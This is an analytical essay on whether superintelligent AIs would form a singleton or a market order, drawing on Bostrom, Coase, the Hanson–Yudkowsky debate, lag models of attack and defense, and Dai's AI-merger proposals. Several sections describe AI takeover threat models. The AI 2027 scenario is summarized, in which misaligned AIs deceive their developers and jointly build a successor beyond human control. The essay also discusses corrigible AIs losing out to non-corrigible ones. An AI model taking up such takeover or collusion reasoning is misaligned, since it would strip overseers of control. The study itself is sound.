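# Singleton or market order: how superintelligent systems might coordinate

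## What a singleton and a market order are

A singleton is a world order in which one agency has the final say. In a market order, separate owners, each with their own goals, coordinate through property, contracts and prices. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers use the two ideas to think about a future in which superintelligent AI systems make most economic decisions. Such systems would far exceed the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. They might act as one agent with one set of goals, or they might stay separate and deal with each other much as companies do now.

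If millions of AI systems need the same chips and electricity at the same time, a single plan could determine which of them run, or the owners of the chips could take bids. In Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*, OpenAI's president predicts that the world will not have enough computing power to meet demand, with perhaps 10 to 20 million people using AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) so far.

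For now, companies rent many of these chips by the hour in private deals. Two buyers of identical capacity can pay very different rates without knowing it (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*). The exchange operator CME Group planned to start trading futures on those rents on 5 October, which would have created a public reference price, but the contracts did not get regulatory approval in time (The Information, *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*). On 29 October the US derivatives regulator was still weighing the matter, with more than 100 responses to its request for input (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*). The chip market therefore remains opaque, and it needs a regulator's permission to become clearer.

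### Bostrom's definition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It can also exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies or alien civilizations lay within reach. Many singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect each other.

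The definition doesn't specify what kind of agency a singleton is. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine, if no other entity had the power to threaten the machine or thwart its plans.

Two of Bostrom's examples of a singleton have no ruler. In one, all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures come to accept the same basic values, and the "agency" consists of those values and everyone who holds them. In the other, a moral code that requires its followers to favor one another spreads until everyone follows it. Once enough agents obey the code and can monitor and enforce compliance, the holdouts may do better by joining. If the code is detailed enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behavior worldwide, the result is a singleton.

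A singleton also need not be monolithic. It could contain many kinds of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A superintelligent machine might enforce only a few background conditions, such as security, so that those living under it would hardly ever notice it. At the other extreme, according to the LessWrong forum's encyclopedia entry *Singleton*, a singleton need not support a civilization and might obliterate one on coming to power. For Bostrom, all these singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems such as arms races, which he weighs against the danger that a bad singleton would ruin a whole civilization at once.

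Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. He calls this an open question but thinks it is "more likely true than not". His main evidence is historical: people have organized themselves in ever larger units, from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. He adds that better surveillance and artificial intelligence could help a singleton form, while wider use of cryptography could make a centralized one harder to build. An agency with a decisive lead in AI could use it to stop others from catching up, and a singleton, once formed, might last forever.

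The historical trend is weak support for the hypothesis. It has so far produced about two hundred sovereign states and no authority above them. The last step, to a singleton, would also differ from the earlier ones because a singleton would have no outside rival to hold it together. The hypothesis sets no date, and its broad definition of a singleton makes it easier to satisfy. Someone who doubts that any machine or government will ever rule the world could still accept it if they expect advanced cultures to come to want the same things.

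### Final power and the allocation of resources

Markets need rules and someone to enforce them. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that voluntary trade depends on property, contract and agency law, and that people built these institutions for human traders. Coase (1991), in his Nobel lecture *The Institutional Structure of Production*, said that people on a market trade rights to do certain things, and that the legal system establishes those rights. If the enforcer is an authority that nobody can challenge, the market operates inside a singleton.

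"Singleton" therefore describes who holds final power, while "market order" describes how resources are allocated. People in the debate often confuse the two. A market order can exist with or without a singleton, and so can other ways of allocating resources.

| | Prices allocate resources | Resources move without prices |
|---|---|---|
| **One final power** | A superintelligent machine guarantees security and property, and the inhabitants trade | A world government assigns every chip and power plant according to a plan |
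| **Several final powers** | Independent AI systems own chips and energy and rent them to one another | Rival AI systems arm against each other, or divide territory by treaty |

Communist Russia came close to the planned case within its own borders. According to Coase, Lenin had said that its economy would be run as one big factory. But Russia had rivals abroad, so it was never a singleton. "Multipolar" describes any world with several independent powers at the top, so it covers both cases in the bottom row.

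Whether one power rules is a separate question from whether there is a market, so an argument that settles one may leave the other open. A proof that central planning wastes resources would not count against a singleton that lets its inhabitants trade. A demonstration that one AI system will defeat all others would not show whether that system will then use prices. Several powers that never fight may still not have a market, because they can settle their affairs through threats and treaties without prices.

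### What a price does

Suppose a data center has 100 chips free for one hour, and three AI systems could use a total of 150. A drug-design system can use 60 chips and gains $9 from each. A translation service can use 50 and gains $5 from each. A system that sorts old archives can use 40 and gains $2 from each.

At a rent of $1, all three systems request their full number of chips, and the data center is 50 short. When the owner raises the rent past $2, the archive system drops out, but the other two still request 110 chips. The shortage ends at $5, because the translation service then gains nothing from renting one chip more or less. The drug-design system takes its 60 chips and the translation service takes the remaining 40. Before rent, the total gain for the hour is 60 × $9 plus 40 × $5, or $740. If the owner had instead given each system two-thirds of its original request, the gain would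 have been $580.

Each system compared the $5 rent with its own gain, so nobody had to list the chip's uses. The rent also lets anyone who can supply another chip for less than $5 an hour profit by doing so, and it gives the archive system a reason to wait for a cheaper hour.

A planner who knew all three gains would hand out the chips in the same way. One more chip would go to the translation service and add $5 to the total. Economists call that $5 a shadow price, which is the value of one more unit to the planner's objective, whether or not anyone buys or sells. But the planner must first learn the gains, and the economist Friedrich Hayek built a famous case against central planning on that difficulty.

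Prices have weaknesses too. A rich system with a trivial use for the chips can outbid a poor one with an urgent use. Prices also work well only if bids reflect what the bidders' owners want, and Hadfield and Koh warn that AI agents buying on people's behalf may misread their preferences. Independent mistakes will tend to cancel out in a large market, but if many agents err in the same direction, prices may stop reflecting what people want.

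### Why firms exist

Even in market economies, many resources are allocated without prices. Coase (1937) observed in *The Nature of the Firm* that a workman who moves from one department to another usually does so because he is ordered to, not because relative prices have changed. A department store can assign floor space to its sections or let them bid for it, and a company with its own data center can allocate its chips in either way.

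As a student around 1931, Coase was puzzled that Western economists said nobody could run Russia as one big factory, when Western managers already ran factories, some of them extremely large, by plan. He wondered why anyone needed managers if prices could coordinate everything.

His answer was that using prices costs something. A buyer has to find out prices, negotiate, draw up a contract, inspect the goods and settle disputes. Economists now call these transaction costs. A firm saves some of them by replacing many contracts with one, in which an employee agrees to follow directions within certain limits. This is most useful when the buyer doesn't yet know what the work will be, because an employer can hire someone for a year and decide the tasks later.

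Coase gave three reasons why the economy is not one big firm. As a firm grows, the cost of organizing each additional transaction may rise. Its managers may also make more mistakes about where labor and materials are worth most. And some of what it buys may become more expensive, for instance because people would rather run a small business than a department in a large one. A firm therefore tends to grow until organizing one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market, or as much as another firm would spend to organize it.

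In *Theory of the Firm*, Michael Jensen and William Meckling (1976) described a further cost of delegating work, which they called agency costs. A principal is the person on whose behalf an agent acts, and the two rarely want exactly the same thing. Agency costs are the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guarantees of good conduct, and the loss that remains because the agent still makes some choices the principal would not have made. Jensen and Meckling found these costs in every cooperative effort, not only in firms, and gave the writing of their own paper as an example.

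Coase's theory describes firms under competition, which limits how far it applies to a singleton. He noted that firms arise voluntarily, while a state imposes economic planning on industry. A firm that plans badly loses business to other firms or to the open market, and that pressure keeps the amount of planning near its best level. A singleton faces no such pressure, so if it plans too much, it has to discover the mistake by itself.

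### How AI changes the two costs

AI could make markets cheaper to use. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues write that AI agents may come to learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and check compliance at very low cost. They expect large shifts in what firms make for themselves and what they buy. *The Headless Firm* (2026) concludes that the efficient size of a firm may shrink, though unevenly, since some systems are too costly to separate or replace.

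AI could also make organizations cheaper to run. Hadfield and Koh suggest that the obstacles that limit the growth of firms are specific to humans. People communicate slowly and know more than they can put into words, and most dislike work and need supervision. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers might design them not to shirk. In one economic model that Hadfield and Koh describe, falling organizational costs help to shift an economy suddenly from many specialized firms to a few large ones that span many industries. But they caution that developers cannot yet be sure what goals their AI systems pursue, so a firm staffed by AI agents might avoid the cost of shirking but incur new costs from misaligned agents.

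Coase had met the same difficulty with the telephone, which made it easier both to manage a distant branch and to buy from a distant supplier. He wrote in a footnote that the size of firms would depend on whether the cost of organizing work internally or the cost of using the market fell more. Suppose a task costs $10 to arrange on the market and $8 to organize inside a firm, so firms keep it inside. If AI cuts the market cost to $2 and the internal cost to $4, the task moves to the market, but if AI cuts them to $5 and $2, it stays inside. Better forecasting also helps markets by allowing more detailed contracts, and helps large organizations by preventing managers' mistakes.

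The same trade-off could appear inside a single AI system. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) follows Coase in arguing that a designer would not turn every parameter of a system into a separate module that competes for resources, because the competition itself uses computation, and beyond some point more competition reveals too little to justify the extra computation.

None of this work measures the two costs for superintelligent systems, and Shahidi and colleagues explicitly exclude superintelligence. Low organizing costs alone would not create a singleton, because a firm that produced everything in the world might still be subject to one or more governments.

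Some writers expect one system to get ahead of all others, and some expect AIs to merge their goals instead of trading. Others hold that civilization is already a superintelligence built on voluntary exchange, or that a market of copied human minds would persist. Critics of the market views reply that unchecked competition would use up the surplus it creates, both on Earth and in the settlement of space. Another proposal would keep a market inside a central authority. The writers disagree about whether different values can be combined into one goal, whether a unified system would still need prices, what the behavior of present AI agents suggests, and what each order would leave to humans.

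## One system gets ahead of all others

A singleton could arise from a race between AI projects, without anyone planning a world government or agreeing to one. If one project gets ahead and can use its AI to improve that AI, it may advance faster than its rivals and turn a small early lead into a large one. The lead is decisive once the project could stop everyone else from catching up.

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in blog posts about whether one AI system would get ahead of all others. Their posts and comments fill most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky thought an AI able to redesign itself could outpace the rest of the world. Hanson expected progress to keep coming from many groups that trade with and copy each other.

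### What lets a winner pull ahead

Hanson began on 12 November with an imaginary company called UberTool. It spends millions on tools that help improve each other, keeps the best versions to itself, and emerges only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance.

The nearest real case Hanson knew was that of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose team built tools to help it build better tools. In 1968 the team showed the public the computer mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of makers and users.

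Hanson also listed conditions that widen or narrow the gap between the leading competitor and the rest. The gap grows when past wins make the next win easier, when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when whoever reaches a resource first can easily defend it. It shrinks when information leaks, when firms share standards, and when they need each other's products. He thought that farming and industry had produced less lopsided winners than some earlier transitions, mainly because information had come to leak more easily.

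Yudkowsky accepted the list and added to it. His most important addition was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. He thought this helped explain why human brains had taken over the planet and Engelbart's team had not.

### "Total Tech Wars"

Hanson's 29 November post "Total Tech Wars" responded to a scenario of Yudkowsky's about emulations, which are software copies of human brains. In the scenario, the first state to run researchers as emulations has a one-day lead. If advanced nanotechnology already exists, the emulations might run at 100,000 times human speed after one hour and a million times after two. The state could publish its method, but it would have to trust that none of its partners was hiding a faster one.

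Hanson replied that people can frame any new technology as a war, because every new technology makes some people richer than others. In a total war, each side believes the other wants complete victory and every gain for one is a loss for the other, so neither has a reason to cooperate. He wrote that such a war exists "exactly when any substantial group believes it exists". A laboratory that expects its rivals to seize everything will hide its work and prepare to fight, and rivals who notice will do the same.

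He contrasted this with ordinary economic life, where most conflicts take place within systems of peace and property, and winners rarely hurt others much by spending their gains. Firms that expect other firms to seek profits can depend on them. He added that governments have wasted money on many projects because they believed their region had to win some technological race, and that they tend to overestimate the advantage of being first.

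Hanson allowed that one group could get ahead suddenly. If it made the last breakthrough in modeling brains when computers were already far cheaper than human wages, it could gain enormous wealth at once and might turn that wealth into military power if it saw itself at war. But if the modeling was ready before computers became cheap, brain emulations would displace human workers gradually.

Yudkowsky answered in the comments by imagining an AI that does not share human values and has just gained a decisive first-mover advantage. Judged by its own goals, sharing its technology and trading would be worth 10 units to it, and taking over the universe would be worth 1,000. He expected the AI to take over because that was worth more to it, even if it hated no one.

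These illustrative numbers describe an AI that is sure to win. If a takeover might fail, and failure is worth 0, the AI should attack if its chance of success is above 1 percent. If failure is worth minus 1,000 units, it needs a chance slightly above 50 percent. If failure is worth 0 but trade is worth 900, it needs a chance above 90 percent. The comparison therefore assumes a decisive lead and doesn't show that any AI will get one.

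Yudkowsky also described three landscapes that a technology might have:

- **Smooth:** nobody comes to dominate, even if competitors share nothing.
- **Steep:** one competitor pulls ahead through compound growth if nobody shares. If they do share, the leader controls only a small part of the progress and can't dominate.
- **Cliffs:** even after everyone has shared everything, one more discovery gives somebody the option of taking over. A competitor might also leave the sharing agreement, keep reading what the others publish, and get ahead in private.

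He thought that nanotechnology was probably steep and that AI had cliffs. He argued that the expectation of war can bring the war about only on the steep landscape. This was a good answer to Hanson's charge that the fear of a winner creates one, because it separates cases where beliefs decide the outcome from cases where the technology does. But it gave no reason to think that AI has cliffs. Hanson said that he was still waiting for that argument, and that it would have to be very strong to show that AI is far more winner-take-all than any earlier technology.

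### "Singletons Rule OK"

Yudkowsky replied at greater length the next day in "Singletons Rule OK". He called a technology winner-take-all if some local group or system tends to end up with the option of becoming a singleton in Bostrom's sense. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would use that option and take every resource, including the atoms in human bodies. Other possible minds could have the same option and leave people alone.

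He thought the future without a singleton was the abhorrent one. If many agents could attack each other at any time, they would waste resources on defense and deterrence, and nobody could stop one of them from keeping an enormous population of captive minds. He wanted a few rules that would hold everywhere. If no AI could improve fast enough to take over, he would have tried for a constitution controlled by a majority vote of uploaded minds.

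Hanson agreed that people might want a singleton if they could choose what kind, but he worried about the war it might take to create one. He wrote that telling the world you are building an AI that will take over sounds like a declaration of total war. Yudkowsky objected that he cooperated with the world every time he shopped at a supermarket. Hanson compared the case to a human who steps on an ant. The human may not think of it as war, but he could get badly hurt if he announces his intention and has underestimated the ant. In the same way, a project may start a serious conflict by announcing that it will take over the world, even if it cannot.

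Much of their disagreement was about speed. In "Stuck In Throat", also from 30 November, Hanson summarized Yudkowsky as expecting an AI to go from much stupider than humans to much smarter in less than a week. Hanson found the growth rate the hardest part to believe. A doubling time of an hour, for example, would be far shorter than one team's usual lead over another or the time others need to react. He also said he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition if he accepted the assumptions.

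### Lag, attack and defense

In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein describe the race more precisely, using two AIs that both seek power. The second starts later than the first, and this delay is called the lag. Each needs time to become capable of acting. After that, the first needs time to plan and carry out an attack, and the second needs time to build a defense. An attack permanently disables a rival that has no defense, while a completed defense always holds.

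The first AI wins if

attack time < lag + defense time.

The time each AI needs to become capable appears on both sides and cancels out, so in this simple model it doesn't matter whether that stage takes a week or ten years. The formula also favors the leader, since a follower that can defend itself exactly as fast as the leader can attack still loses because it starts later.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then treat the values as uncertain. With an average lag of 60 days, an attack time of 6 and a defense time of 3, the first AI almost certainly wins. With a lag of 15 days, an attack time of 30 and a defense time of 3, its chance of winning is about 0.3 percent.

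Speed still matters, but a general speedup of AI helps the leader only if its rivals don't catch up correspondingly faster. Suppose the second AI becomes capable 90 days after the first, an attack takes 200 days and a defense takes 60. Counting from the day the first AI becomes capable, the second is safe on day 150, before the attack on day 200. If both AIs work ten times as fast but the lag stays at 90 days, the attack comes on day 20 and the defense would be ready only on day 96, so the first AI wins. If the lag also shrinks tenfold, to 9 days, the defense is ready on day 15 and both survive.

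It is uncertain whether attack is faster than defense. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite research on cyberattacks suggesting that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little. If a program has 100 flaws and each side finds one at random, the defender has only a 1 percent chance of having fixed the flaw that the attacker uses. But a defender that invests enough to find nearly all the flaws can stop most attacks. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively assign a high probability to attack being faster. Cyberattacks are an imperfect guide, though, because a rival with its own factories, power plants and armed protectors might survive the loss of its computers.

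More rivals make a takeover harder, because the leader has to divide its effort among them and beat every one. If it had an independent 90 percent chance of beating each rival, its chance of beating them all would be 59 percent with five rivals and 35 percent with ten. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has more reason to defend itself than to attack. The model leaves out bargains, including agreements to merge, because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that such AIs could trust each other to keep them.

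### What a three-month lead is worth

If capability doubles at a steady rate, the ratio of the leader's capability to a follower's is 2 raised to the power of the leader's lead time divided by the doubling time. With a three-month lead and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the leader is 0.83 doublings ahead and about 1.8 times as capable. With a doubling time of two weeks, the same lead contains 6.5 doublings, and the ratio is about 90. With the one-hour doubling time that Hanson found so hard to believe, a one-day lead would give a ratio of nearly 17 million.

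A system that is 90 times as capable as a rival doesn't necessarily have 90 times the power, because it has to act through chips, electricity, money, factories and people, and the supply of these may grow much more slowly than its capability. Researchers who study conflict use contest functions to turn each side's resources into a chance of winning. In one simple kind, the leader's odds of winning equal the ratio of its capability to its rival's, raised to an exponent. The exponent is high in contests where even a modest edge nearly always wins, and lower where luck, terrain or stockpiles matter more.

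| Doubling time, with a three-month lag | Ratio of capability | Leader's chance, power of 1/5 | Leader's chance, power of 1 | Leader's chance, power of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 1.8 | 53% | 64% | 95% |
| Two weeks | 90 | 71% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

So depending on the kind of contest, a modest lead could be decisive or a huge lead could still leave substantial doubt about the outcome. Nobody knows which row or column would describe a conflict between superintelligent systems.

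Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also differ here from Bostrom, who argued that the shape of growth matters. In his example, a project with a six-month lead takes nine months to go from human level to the point where its AI drives most of its own improvement, and only three more to reach strong superintelligence. It therefore reaches strong superintelligence three months before its rival's AI begins to drive most of its own improvement. The shape of growth makes no difference in the simple model, where only the three times count. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that it does matter once the chance of winning depends on relative capability.

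### The lead between developers in 2026

No developer had a clear public lead in late 2026. On an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). OpenAI's model set a record in mathematics, while Anthropic's led in software engineering by 167 to 164. By November, the two companies' newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, were roughly tied at the top of the index.

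Other tests separate them more. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees, but Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on a benchmark of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, biology and finance, but found it weak at software engineering. Different models lead on different tests, which is closer to Hanson's picture of competitors in different niches than to one system ahead in everything.

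Yet a near tie now is weak evidence against a later takeoff. Yudkowsky's scenario, as Hanson summarized it, starts slowly and quietly, so it allows for years in which nobody is far ahead. The tie does count against the idea that the current leader in AI already has an advantage that rivals cannot match.

The difference in chips is sharper between developers in different countries. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Comparing two sites doesn't measure the gap between two countries, but it does suggest that Chinese developers would have trouble matching a sudden American advance that depended on very large amounts of computing power, even if they learned how it worked.

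### Whether AI already speeds up its own progress

The doubling time of 3.6 months in the calculation comes from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measured models' time horizons on tasks that are largely about software. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. A model with twice the time horizon is not twice as powerful, or even twice as useful.

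Progress is also uneven. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Developers can train a model on tasks whose answers a computer can check, but it may take months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice. If AI remains weak at such choices, the pace of progress will still depend partly on people.

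Even so, progress at one leading company has sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of this acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers.

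If the pace of progress doubled, cutting the doubling time from 3.6 months to 1.8, a three-month lead would give a ratio of 3.2, still far short of the two-week case. Reaching 90 with the same lead would require progress about eight times as fast as now.

That could happen if the acceleration feeds on itself. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation would then give superintelligence within a year. Tom Davidson is more cautious in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He divides the feedback loop into three steps: better AI supplies more research labor, more labor adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The evidence made him much more confident in the first step. He is less sure of the second, because researchers also need computing power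 for experiments. A twofold speedup rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would prevent acceleration from the start, but a shortage could still limit it later.

Google DeepMind has given two different accounts of how much AI is speeding up its own development. In October 2026 it reported no significant speedup, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. The two accounts might use different definitions, or something might have changed in a month. Neither can be compared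 directly with METR's figure for Anthropic, so it is unclear whether self-improvement is widening the gap between developers or moving them all forward at a similar pace.

Outsiders can compare released models, but the lag that would matter in a takeover is between companies' best internal systems. METR had unusual access to Anthropic, yet Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Hanson expected leaks of such information to keep competitors close together. If AI is steep in Yudkowsky's sense, successful secrecy could produce a single winner, an outcome that sharing would prevent.

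## AIs merge instead of trading

A singleton could also form by agreement. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubted that AIs could trust each other enough for this, but the computer engineer Wei Dai had argued in 2008 that AIs might be unusually good at making a merger agreement binding. They could build a new AI together, hand it everything they own, and shut themselves down.

### Trade or merge

Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008) starts with two corporations that want to cooperate. If they trade, they face transaction costs and miss some good deals because each side hides what it knows. If they merge, they avoid some of these losses but have higher agency costs.

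Two AIs have the same choice. They can merge by creating a third AI that tries to maximize a weighted average of their utility functions, and giving it all their information and assets. (A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and an agent acts to maximize that number on average.) The original AIs have to check only once, while building the new AI, that it will pursue the agreed mixture. After that, they don't need to supervise an employee or enforce a contract.

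If two firms lose $3 million a year to the costs of trading, and a merger would replace this with $5 million a year in agency costs, they should stay separate. If two AIs lose the same $3 million a year but can merge by spending $40 million once on verification, the merger pays for itself in under 14 years, ignoring interest. An AI that expects to exist for thousands of years should find that worthwhile.

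The calculation changes if the check can fail. If the two AIs own $10 billion between them, and there is a 1 percent chance that the successor has a hidden flaw and wastes it all, the expected loss is $100 million, or about 33 years of trading costs. Dai's argument therefore holds only if verification is very reliable as well as affordable.

He concluded that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a singleton, even if none of them had a decisive lead or had lost a war.

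Dai was less sure about minds that cannot merge but can modify themselves. A group of them could adopt the same combined utility function if someone, such as a trusted third party, could verify and enforce the change. But they might stop short of a singleton, because once only two groups were left, there would be no third party to trust. Two months later, in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), he noted that standard decision theory can block mergers that both AIs would want.

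### How the merger would work

In later forum discussions, Dai and others divided the merger into four steps. The AIs bargain over the design of a new AI, build it where both can watch, gradually transfer their resources to it, and then shut down.

The bargain has to leave each AI better off than it would be without one. Suppose two AIs control 100 units of resources, a war would destroy 20 of them, and the first AI has a 60 percent chance of winning the other 80. The first AI can expect 48 units from a war and the second can expect 32, so both should accept a split of 60 and 40. But if each thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning, each expects 64 units, and no split of the 100 units can give both that much.

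They therefore need to agree on the facts first, which is hard if one of them has a secret weapon that loses its value once the other knows about it. One suggested remedy is for the other AI to promise a larger share if an agreed procedure confirms that the weapon exists. Critics replied that both sides would have to trust whatever carries out the procedure, and that this is the kind of trust the merger was supposed to create.

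As the AIs build the new AI under joint watch, they have to make sure that it runs only the agreed program. Dai thought this would be much easier than proving what program an existing AI runs. An existing AI can show its rival a harmless program while running a different one, but if two AIs assemble a machine together, each can inspect every part as it goes in.

Neither AI should be able to gain by stopping the transfer halfway. The two could program the successor so that if either AI fails to hand over its resources, the successor acts exactly as the other AI would. An AI that has kept its side of the deal then loses nothing if the other cheats.

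The shutdown must not leave any copy of either original AI with enough resources to threaten the successor. Software is easy to copy and hide, so neither AI can be certain that the other is gone. But by this stage the successor should control nearly all the chips and power plants, so a hidden copy with a few computers could not do much against it.

### A treaty built into a successor

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar merger in a fictional scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI. In one of its two endings, the leading American and Chinese AIs both have goals their developers didn't intend. While their countries arm against each other, the AIs propose a peace deal under which a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, will replace them both. Consensus-1 is officially meant to help both countries flourish, but it actually carries out a compromise between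 the two AIs' own goals, and it has no rival once it is installed.

Only two powerful AIs are left in *AI 2027*, which is where Dai thought the process might stop if minds cannot merge. *AI 2027* relies on gradual replacement instead of a third party to enforce the deal. If one side breaks the deal when the replacement is 30 percent complete, it has to fight the 30 percent of its own infrastructure that already runs the successor AI, as well as all of its adversary's infrastructure. Either side could hide a data center, but once the successor runs on most of that side's chips, it will search for the hidden ones.

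This protection is weakest at the start, when a side that breaks the deal meets hardly any resistance at home, but neither side has given up much by then. It would be worse if one party had secretly corrupted the successor, because each step of the transfer would give that AI more power. The plan requires a reliable way to give a superintelligence chosen goals. *AI 2027* describes this as impossible today but easy once someone has solved the problem of aligning superintelligences.

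A later scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), describes a far more demanding deal. Three AIs agree to divide space, 50 percent to one and 25 percent to each of the others, and design a Consensus-1 to enforce the split. Consensus-1 needs chips that can run nothing else, and making enough of them takes nearly a year. In the meantime, governments shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power, cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips, and have to hope that they have kept undeclared computing power below 5 percent. Even then, the AIs are only "fairly certain" that the successor will honor their agreement.

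This second Consensus-1 works more like a government that protects property. The three AIs keep their own goals and survive to use their shares. This version is easier to design because a rule about who gets which part of space is simpler to write down than everything an AI values.

The second scenario took the idea of such a successor from the first, so the two are not independent evidence that AIs would choose one. However, the second scenario's author also tried endings without a Consensus-1, or with one that served many nations, and found problems with both.

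States could use a milder version of the same idea. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes AI agents that carry out their government's instructions except where doing so would breach a particular treaty. Each government would keep its own agents and goals, and rely on the agents' design to show other governments that it will comply.

### Whether a trained network has goals to combine

Two AIs that build a machine together can see which program goes into it, but they may still not know what the program will do. Current AI systems are neural networks, whose behavior depends on a vast number of parameters set during training. An engineer with a perfect copy of those parameters still can't simply read the network's goals from them. A network may also have no separate part that works as a utility function, in which case the AIs would have nothing obvious to average.

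The AIs in *AI 2027* have this problem too. Agent-4, which designs the American AI that later makes the deal, has "a sprawling collection of conflicting heuristics" and can't tell which of its preferences are its real goals. It avoids the question by giving its successor the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. That may be enough when one AI builds a successor for itself, but two rivals building one together would still have to agree on what it should do when making the world safer for one makes it less safe for the other.

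Dai replied to this objection in 2019 that AIs would not need to write down their utility functions. They could isolate the parts of their networks that encode those functions and build a successor that maximizes a weighted average of the outputs. Some AIs' goals might be too entangled for this, but he expected AIs with separable goals to be nearly as intelligent and to outcompete them by merging and coordinating better.

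This reply is plausible for a distant future with many kinds of AI. It is weaker while companies are still choosing which AIs to build, because separable goals bring no advantage until an AI has another to merge with and a trustworthy way to check the result. Until then, companies will choose designs that do useful work, and those may have thoroughly entangled goals.

Critics also doubted that cooperation always wins. In evolution, an organism that benefits from cooperation without contributing can do better than one that contributes. Dai answered that he meant cooperation with some mechanism to make it mutual. His case for a competitive advantage therefore also depends on verification.

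If he is right, the advantage creates a problem for AI safety. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai considered a corrigible AI, which allows a human to shut it down or change how it works. Such an AI apparently could not merge with one that isn't corrigible, because a human could then switch off the successor or rewrite the deal. Safer AIs might lose to less safe ones for that reason alone. He added that AIs able to merge would have no reason to use laws to keep the peace among themselves, so humans could not count on those laws to protect human property.

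### Copies that share one goal

A second route to very large organizations does not require combining different goals. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai (2019) imagined a company whose workers are all copies of one AI loyal to the chief executive. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.) Large companies have advantages such as spreading fixed costs over more sales, but the rising cost of coordinating people limits their growth. Copies of one AI would avoid almost all the coordination costs that come from differing values.

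Differences in values cause losses partly because they give people a reason to lie. Suppose a monopolist can supply a machine part for $1, and one customer values it at $10 and another at $4. If the monopolist has to charge both the same price, it earns $6 by selling to both at $4, or almost $9 by selling only to the first at just under $10. It chooses the higher price, and the second customer goes without a part that was worth $3 more than it cost to make. The monopolist can't solve this by asking customers what the part is worth to them, because the first customer would also say $4. If the seller and both customers were copies with the same goal, the customers would answer honestly and both would get the part.

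In Coase's terms, organizing one more transaction inside the firm might always cost less than using the market, so the firm could expand to include the whole economy. Bostrom made a similar point in *Superintelligence*, noting that an AI with perfectly loyal parts would have no disgruntled employees for competitors to poach or bribe. Carl Shulman applied related reasoning to groups of brain emulations.

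In the comments on Dai's post, the AI researcher Rohin Shah wrote that his experience of large companies was different. His goals had not conflicted with the company's, but its plan was too large and complex for him to understand easily. Copies that agree about everything would still have to tell each other what they know, which takes time and computation.

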